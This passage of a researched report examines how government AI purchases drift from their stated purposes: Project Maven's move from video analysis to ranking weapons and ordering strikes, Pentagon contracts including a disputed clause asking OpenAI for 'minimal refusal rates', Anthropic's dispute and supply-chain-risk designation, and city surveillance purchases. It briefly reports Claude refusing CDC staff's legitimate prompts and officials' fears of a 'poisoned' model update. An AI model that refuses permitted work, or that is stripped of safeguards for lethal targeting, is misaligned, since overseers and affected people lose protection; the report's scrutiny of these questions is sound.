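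It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In August an official told reporters that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Marine Corps nevertheless opened the system to all its commands under an agreement dated October 1, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. That report does not mention the program-of-record transition.

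### From a marked object to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reconstructs how the system works using public demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. The table compares this account with the tasks that Work assigned in 2017.

| Step | Planned in 2017 | Maven Smart System |
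| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather data | Drone video | Drone and satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence, documents and more |
| Detect | Software marks an object and alerts an analyst | Software puts a yellow box around a possible target |
| Confirm | An analyst reviews the alert | A user reviews the box and moves the target into a workflow |
| Match to a weapon | Outside the project | Software proposes and ranks available aircraft or other weapons |
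| Order | Outside the project | A user chooses an option and orders the strike |
| Check the result | Outside the project | A user watches the effects through sensor feeds |

The ranking takes into account each option's distance from the target, its fuel and the time it would need to get there. Commanders had always done this work, but with separate programs and many more people. The version used by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models now let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models in the system, before the company's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

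A person still makes the decision to strike, so Cukor's 2017 assurance about target selection has not exactly been broken. But that decision may now involve much less deliberation. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the software's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

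CSIS argues that the system speeds up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigor. Its best evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on over 2,000. The saving in labor is impressive, but the exercises provide little evidence of how often 20 people would catch the software's mistakes in combat.

### The Iran war

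The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

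These figures show that Maven was part of the targeting process, but not what it contributed to any one strike. Terrill reports that officials said Maven helped identify more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley said in a court statement that the AI model Grok helped hit 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Both systems may have played a part in the same strikes. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's public demonstration of Maven wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

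One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Pigman also describes the attack, but neither writer establishes whether Maven put the building on a target list.

### Function creep or a broad mandate?

Pigman describes the original project as a "narrow experiment". On that reading, Maven is a clear case of function creep, in which the Pentagon introduced a tool for tired analysts and ended up with one for ordering strikes. Stanley tells a similar story, but with approval. In his testimony, Maven started from "a single, urgent tactical challenge", and its engineers then discovered that good detections were of little use to people switching between eight screens. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring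 and Management for Project Maven* (2022) had also shortened the history by giving the team's 2017 mission as automating video analysis, which Work had called only the first task.

The other reading is that the mandate was always broad and officials publicized only its first task. The memo supports this for everything up to about 2020. Moving from drones to satellites, or from ISIS trucks to Russian tanks, was the expansion Work had ordered. Critics who say these steps departed from the original purpose are comparing them with a press article instead of the memo.

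The broad mandate does not explain the bottom half of the table above, because ranking weapons and ordering strikes are operations and Work had confined the project to intelligence. It explains even less about the system's latest uses, which include logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A system that also transmits the order for a strike needs different tests and different people in charge from one that only informs the strike, even though finding ISIS vehicles was only ever useful because somebody might attack them.

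The military has a good case that Maven met real needs. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Cukor said that before these tools his colleagues spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. According to the US Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*, the service bought access in 2025 after one of its main combat formations submitted an urgent request for an AI-enabled command system. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it", and that it would not have grown so fast if it had been a program of record from the start. Better detection might also spare civilians, but Kraus notes that faster targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, and the overall effect on civilian deaths is unknown.

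Project Maven's growth was only partly public. Officials published budget documents, announced contracts and demonstrated the whole sequence on video. But Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google controversy, and that its budget is classified, although some figures appear in unclassified documents. The inspector general's first evaluation, the *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), is also classified. When DefenseScoop asked in 2026 how the latest transfer between offices differed from the one in 2023, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operations security.

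Koops's test for function creep is whether people recognized the change as a change in kind. Some people plainly didn't. In April 2026 the former senior official was still discussing the use of Maven to direct strikes as something that might happen "in theory", a few weeks after Stanley had shown the public how it worked. Probasco, who admires the system, thought it was moving into areas that Congress would want to oversee more closely. By Koops's standard, the move from intelligence into strikes could fairly be called function creep, but the earlier spread within intelligence could not.

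Of the four kinds of gap, the evidence best supports gap 2, a requirement that changed along the way, provided that "the contract" includes all the agreements since 2017. Engineers had to build the strike functions, so this was more than a new use for old software. There was also a gap from the start (gap 1) between the department's public account and the project's charter, but it concerned how many kinds of intelligence the project would cover. The memo does not show that officials were already planning a strike platform. Gap 3, a change in use, probably opened when the 18th Airborne Corps began using the platform for targeting, but if Palantir had designed it for targeting by 2020, the corps was using it as intended. Palantir's early statements of work could settle the question, but the information-request exemption makes them hard to get. The failure in Somalia is a weak example of gap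 4, because Cukor had said only that analysts would "eventually" do twice as much work.

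## What did the Pentagon's 2025 and 2026 contracts ask AI companies to build?

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. Part of the contract file became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages from the agreements and their later modifications. The news site got the pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials had blacked out much of the text.

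### A broad announcement and broad agreements

The stated purpose was to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Agentic software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. CDAO's head, Doug Matty, named warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems as areas of use, which together cover most of what a military does.

| | Announcement, July 2025 | Contract papers |
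| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI | "Improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" |
| Products | Agentic workflows | Prototypes for warfighting, decision-making, logistics and intelligence |
| Other work by the companies | Not described | Briefings, training, war games, risk forecasts, advice on AI strategy |
| Information the companies may receive | Not described | Test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, plans for adopting AI |
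| Later additions | Not described | New deliverables, with the descriptions blacked out |

The stated purpose is so broad that the comparison shows no clear case of gap 1. The main omission from the announcement was how closely the Pentagon and the companies would work together. CDAO did write that the awards would help the companies understand national security needs, but under the agreements information goes both ways. The Pentagon may share its operational problems and plans, and the companies advise it on AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI.

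This arrangement makes sense for a buyer that struggles to describe AI products, as officials in the 2023 procurement interviews did. But it also lets the companies influence the strategy that will determine what the Pentagon buys from them next.

The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the labs' forecasts so far have included little evidence. Her objection is less serious for Anthropic's model, Claude, because the Pentagon had another source of information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the dispute described below, includes undisputed evidence that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new Claude model before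 approving it for operations.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that engineers were working with the Pentagon on systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language The Intercept quotes is vaguer. All four companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", a phrase that could refer to an armed drone or a driverless supply truck.

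Later versions of the agreements listed more deliverables, but officials blacked out the descriptions of the new items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the additions filled in details of the original work or gave the companies a new mission. GAO's counts of software changes in weapons programs also did not separate these two kinds of change, though GAO could have asked to see the changes.

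A later modification dated February 27, 2026 extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. OpenAI agreed to embed engineers with the military, including in the headquarters that run operations. A section headed "System Oversight" is completely blacked out. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence about their oversight because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

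### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement whose deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. By contrast, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

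Whether OpenAI ever agreed to that definition is in dispute. The events ran as follows.

1. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a page recording their agreement to an expanded P00003.
2. The Intercept requested only final, signed contract papers and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The Pentagon released the version with the refusal clause, which carries no draft marking.
3. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version.
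4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full account of the error. He then stopped answering.
6. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

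No corrected P00003 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if the clause had been in force on February 6 and a later modification had replaced it.

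OpenAI's account is plausible. A draft and a final version can carry the same number, agencies sometimes release the wrong files, and a lawyer who relied on the Pentagon's file would have repeated its mistake. The signed page could belong to a final text without the clause. The terms of the request and the lawyer's first answer support the other reading. The Intercept discloses in its article that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

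Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wrote the requirement, and it listed low refusal rates among the deliverables OpenAI would owe. If OpenAI is right, a vendor can get such a requirement removed, and the Pentagon's records staff and lawyer could not at first tell which text was binding. If OpenAI is wrong, a requirement that neither party had announced was in force for some period. The papers don't establish what model OpenAI delivered in either case.

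The "Mission Models" remained in the contract after the argument over their definition. The February 27 modification has the same heading for testing and refining them, but officials redacted everything beneath it.

The meaning of "minimal" is also unclear. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant little or no safeguarding. A more benign reading is possible, because ordinary safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Military staff who ask about explosives or enemy tactics would get similar refusals. But because the definition set no threshold and named no requests that the models should still refuse, an official could have read it either way, and a tester could not have established whether OpenAI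 had met it.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

From the beginning, the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic restricted the uses of Claude. According to the court order, the usage policy for the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

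In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

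Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected on principle. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor that can withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

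Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, also raised practical complaints. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but having to call a supplier during an operation is a real problem for an officer.

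Michael's other warnings were less successful in court. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation, but Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could do neither once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems. Government lawyers then argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

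The evidence that cleared Anthropic of this suspicion also shows that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. So the two purpose limits in its earlier agreements depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, and Anthropic would have had no direct way to learn of a breach.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of its technology. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's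 technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day.

The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that Hegseth had issued two designations under different statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

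The first designation used a law that lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California blocked it in March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and read the statute too broadly. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so the ruling does not require it to accept a vendor's limits on what its AI is used for.

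The Pentagon issued the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1 on September 25. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

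The majority's approach could affect many AI companies besides Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, might justify the designation. All large language models are somewhat unpredictable. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the government's lack of trust distinguished Anthropic from other vendors.

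Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, one designation is unlawful and the other stands, which vendors have to consider if they want a purpose limit in a Pentagon contract.

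### Which of OpenAI's limits go beyond existing law?

OpenAI announced that its agreement had three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the prohibitions the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract language. The company added to that language on March 2 after criticism. The table compares each published term with what the law already requires.

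| Published term | Does it add to existing law? |
| --- | --- |
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | No |
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No; it applies only where a rule already does |
| The system will not take other high-stakes decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | No, for the same reason |
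| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass the tests in a Pentagon directive dated January 25, 2023 | Perhaps, if the date fixes that version in place |
| Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333 | No |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Hardly; monitoring under almost any constraint would seem to pass |
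| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit | No |
| Added March 2: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data | Probably, for purchased data |
| Announced March 2: no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement | Yes |
| OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff | Yes |

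The term on purchased data matters because government bodies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says that analyzing enough of this data with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Amodei worried about the same gap in the law. A contract that actually barred the Pentagon from using such data to track Americans would go further than the law does.

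Laperruque (2026) argues in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" loosen the deal's limits on tracking Americans. When the military buys data in bulk, it generally treats any data about Americans as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without, in its own view, deliberately tracking any of them.

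Laperruque adds that the government has long counted only the collection of data as "surveillance", so searching data it already holds may not count. The added language also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could cite to argue that the clause prohibits nothing the law allows.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies is a firmer limit, though OpenAI has published it as something the Pentagon "affirmed" and not as contract text. Laperruque calls it meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could have another office run a task on its behalf, or use the system through a joint task force. The boundary between military and intelligence organizations is also narrow in practice. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract to train staff at Cyber Command, whose former commander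 ran the NSA at the same time and now sits on OpenAI's board. That contract doesn't breach the exclusion, since Cyber Command is a military command with its own agreement, but it shows that an organization's name is a poor guide to its work.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous systems, but the ban on directing weapons depends on what "Department policy" requires, and the text gives no date for that policy. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

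The best part of OpenAI's case is its control over how the model runs. The company says it keeps full discretion over its safety filters, will not supply a model with "guardrails off", and can check for itself whether the Pentagon has crossed a red line. If that description is accurate, the agreement gives OpenAI some means of enforcement. Anthropic's agreement had stricter prohibitions, but the company had no comparable view of how the Pentagon used Claude and no way to enforce those prohibitions. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic.

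The cloud arrangement protects less against weapons uses than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device. But a drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server, though a commander would be unwise to rely on that in combat. The arrangement also doesn't prevent a person from approving targets that a cloud model proposes, which is how officers already use Maven.

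Laperruque wondered why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the limits it had just rejected from Anthropic, and much of the answer is probably that the limits were different. Anthropic wanted two uses prohibited whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" along with limits that mostly defer to the law. Hegseth's position that the military must have access "for every LAWFUL purpose" remained almost unchanged. The Pentagon can fairly argue that this is right, because Congress and the courts set limits on the military and a company's terms of service have no democratic authority. But people outside the government often cannot find out what it believes the law allows. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data in bulk, and no independent court has ruled on the practice.

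### What the public can check

The agreements are harder to track than ordinary contracts because of their legal form. Poulson reports that the awards to OpenAI and Anthropic are other transaction agreements, which do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website. A second federal database listed such awards, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to another site, where they need an account to see procurement records. Poulson also reports new restrictions on automated downloads, which are a bigger obstacle than the account requirement for anyone trying to track many awards.

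These records matter even for basic facts such as the deals' value. News reports have usually put it at $200 million each, which is the ceiling. Poulson found that, as of spring 2026, the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to OpenAI under its agreement, though that figure may well have risen since.

Classification keeps much of the contract material even from persistent requesters. The Intercept had to sue for the papers and received them more than a year after the companies signed the first agreements. Officials withheld the descriptions of the added deliverables, the oversight section and the current text on "Mission Models", which outsiders would need to compare the requirements with the announcement. Outsiders can learn even less about how the military uses AI on classified networks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran after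 Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it, during the Pentagon's six-month phase-out period. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know.

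## How do cities acquire AI systems without deciding what they are for?

City purchases ought to be easier to check than the Pentagon's, because many councils vote on contracts in open meetings, often with the draft contract attached to the agenda. But a council can approve a contract without deciding what the equipment is for, and sometimes nobody else has decided either.

### Federal grants for police equipment

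*Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) traces how law enforcement agencies in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego got surveillance tools with federal money. Congress greatly increased grants for local police after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Between fiscal 2003 and 2014, one Department of Homeland Security program for large cities awarded $8.4 billion. The grant rules in these cases did not require local elected officials to help choose the equipment, or anyone to write a policy for its use.

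| Place and tool | What elected officials approved or heard | What the city or police got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle, drone | About $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks | A surveillance drone, bought with $82,500 of the grant |
| Seattle, camera network | Cameras to watch port facilities, ferry terminals and the coast | Cameras in residential parts of downtown too, on a network that could track phones |
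| Oakland, data center | A hub combining the sensors of the port and the city | Much what staff had described |
| San Diego region, face recognition | Very little | Tablets that compared a face with local booking photos |

Seattle's council members learned about the drone from the press in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for a federal list of drone operators. "We didn't even know we owned drones," one member, Nick Licata, recalled. They were then told that they had approved it two years earlier.

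Oakland's staff were much more open, writing in 2009 that the center would "ultimately establish a citywide system". A committee approved $2.9 million for it in under two minutes without asking a question, and the full council then passed it in a single vote with dozens of other items. Council members had the facts in 2010 but did not see what they implied. When staff returned in 2013 for more money, shortly after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, residents objected fiercely, and 149 people asked to speak at one meeting. The council restricted the center to the port, and a citizens' task force wrote a list of permitted uses.

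In the San Diego region, a law enforcement data-sharing agency began developing face recognition in 2007, and the public found out in 2013. The agency answered to a committee with nine law enforcement members and six elected ones.

Crump chose these cases because journalists or campaigners had already exposed them, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They do show two separate failures. Seattle's police told the city council too little, and Oakland's council did not understand what it was told.

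Seattle responded in 2013 with the first US ordinance requiring a council vote before any city department acquires surveillance equipment. Departments must also submit rules for using the equipment and handling its data. More than two years later, the police had not brought any purchases to the council. They may have become more cautious, or they may have relied on the exceptions, one of which covers temporary use in a criminal investigation. The ordinance covered only "equipment", which left out face-recognition software, although the police sought approval for that anyway.

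### What a request for proposals settles

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation offices. The researchers found them through personal contacts and referrals, and large cities are overrepresented.

In a formal competition, the city issues a request for proposals and a group of employees scores the replies. One procurement specialist described scoring vendors from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. Technology staff check security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. These criteria work reasonably well for ordinary software, but they leave out how often an AI system is wrong, what data the vendor trained it on and whether it suits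 the city's residents. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

The contract then settles whatever the competition left open. Cities and vendors each start from their own standard templates, and the vendor's covers the terms of service and support. One city that could not reach its vendor found that its contract limited it to five support calls. Cities generally had to sign before they could use a paywalled system. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

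When employees asked harder questions, vendors often cited intellectual property and refused to describe training data or break down accuracy by demographic group. In one city with a mandatory AI review, a technology director rejected a product because the vendor called its performance data "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could not reject products, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Some cities now add standard AI terms to their contracts, but these help only when the city negotiates a contract.

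### Purchases that skip review

Johnson and colleagues conclude, from interviews rather than a count, that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competitions. Employees described several ways this happens.

The simplest way is through a small purchase. Cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a purchasing card without a competition, on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones. This makes sense for office furniture but works badly for AI, because a $20 subscription can process the same confidential records as a million-dollar system. In one city, departments could spend a five-figure sum with almost no central oversight, and another city ran a generative-AI pilot for $5.

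Employees can get free products without even using a purchasing card. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that had no proper way to get people's consent, which risked giving the vendor residents' information. Palantir donated predictive-policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift", according to a footnote in the study. A council that exercises control by voting on spending has no vote on free software, though such software affects residents just as much. One city in the study closes this loophole by requiring a contract and a scope of work even for donations.

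Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves months, but cities often accept the other government's terms without renegotiating them.

The last route requires no decision by the city. Vendors add AI features to software a city already uses, under the existing contract, and some have refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Others could not disable features built into software they depended on. So it is not surprising that one employee told the researchers their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had.

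Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from purchasing, and this review can cover free and cheap tools. It works best where every software request already passes through one online system. Elsewhere, reviewers have to rely on colleagues to report which tools they use.

### San Diego buys streetlights

The best-documented case began as an ordinary purchase of streetlights, and a free trial played a part in it. In December 2016 San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the council to approve a $30.3 million financing deal with General Electric and a purchase from its subsidiary Current. Much of the council's packet, including a draft of the contract, is public in the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016). The table compares the packet with the company's later announcement, Current, powered by GE's *San Diego to Deploy World’s Largest Smart City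 IoT Platform* (2017).

| Record | What the project was for, or could do |
| --- | --- |
| Staff summary for the council | Replace about 14,000 lamps, save $2.4 million a year, support the city's climate plan |
| Draft ordinance | The same savings, plus "traffic control, parking optimization, and public safety" |
| Draft contract, data services | Count vehicles and pedestrians, find parking spaces, supply photos and video on request |
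| Draft contract, hardware | High-definition video "for human consumption", low-resolution video for software, microphones, no externally visible cameras |
| Company announcement, February 2017 | Better traffic and parking, energy savings, public safety, "overall livability" |

The staff summary does not mention cameras. AI software on the light poles counted cars and people in the video, and the company could add new kinds of analysis remotely.

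Under the contract, San Diego would get the data services free for 12 months. In return, the city agreed to introduce the company's representatives to its departments and help find "sponsorship and budget" for keeping the services afterward. The city would therefore install the equipment before looking for people who wanted its data. This made sense for the vendor, but the purpose of the video was deliberately left open.

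The hearings lasted a few minutes. Voice of San Diego, a local news organization, reported in 2019 that members mostly asked about the interest rate and maintenance. One page of the packet listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" among the data services, and nobody asked about it. According to La Prensa San Diego, nobody explicitly mentioned the cameras or microphones at the council meeting. The vote on December 13 was unanimous.

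Members also paid little attention to what the company could do with the recordings. NBC 7 San Diego later reported that the contract gave General Electric full rights to the video and audio. Under the draft, the city owns the raw data but grants the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use, copy and sublicense it as the law permits. In her office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), City Attorney Mara Elliott responded that the city controlled all identifying video and did not share it. Both accounts can be true, since Elliott was describing the city's practice and NBC 7 the company's rights under the contract.

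### The police find the cameras

In August 2018, 20 months after the vote, detectives investigating a downtown killing asked for streetlight video. The equipment needed no changes because the cameras already stored several days of footage, and the free package had included a service from another company, Genetec, that retrieved it. Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon told Voice of San Diego that he was "hooked" from then on.

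Police began privately briefing council members in November 2018, four months before the department posted its rules for using the footage and officials held a meeting for residents. In April 2019, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, two members who had voted for the project, said they had not known about the police access. The following year, Voice of San Diego obtained council calendars showing that police had scheduled briefings with both of them. Sherman said he had forgotten his, and Cate's office said he had been talking about what he knew at the time of the 2016 vote. Their April statements therefore don't show that police hid the access from the council until the press reported it.

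A fact sheet from the City of San Diego (2019) limited police requests to "serious crimes", but the police decided what was serious. According to Elliott's report, the first 246 cases included 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 79 traffic collisions or hit-and-runs, 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping. During the protests against police violence in May and June 2020, police accessed the footage at least 35 times in five days, partly to investigate misdemeanors, according to Tech Policy Press. The city switched the network off later that year.

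### Deception, or no decision?

Some critics think the city's green language was a cover, an accusation that In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* makes in its title. Staff did leave the cameras out of their summary, and the specification required them to be hidden. Voice of San Diego reports that the city considered giving police live access in the project's early phases, so police use was not a complete surprise to everyone at City Hall.

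The project was probably not a police program in disguise. Officials who wanted to hide the cameras would hardly have attached a specification describing them to a public agenda. If it had been a police program, one would also expect the police to have used it before August 2018 and to have had some say in where the cameras went. Elliott reported that they had no say. Her office was defending the program, but Jordon's independent complaint that the cameras weren't always in convenient places for investigators supports her account.

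More likely, several officials knew the cameras could help the police and nobody took responsibility for deciding whether they should. The city's deputy chief operating officer, Erik Caldwell, admitted that officials "could have done a better job of communicating the change". This is still a serious failure. Council members could have found the cameras by reading the exhibits, but staff write summaries because members don't have time to read every exhibit.

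Seattle's camera network comes closer to deception. Police told the council specifically where the cameras would point but left out the residential streets. Crump calls this account "deeply misleading", though she allows that the department may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to involve the council. Oakland's staff can't fairly be accused of deception in 2010, but in 2013 an official did not directly answer a council member who asked whether the cameras were all near the port.

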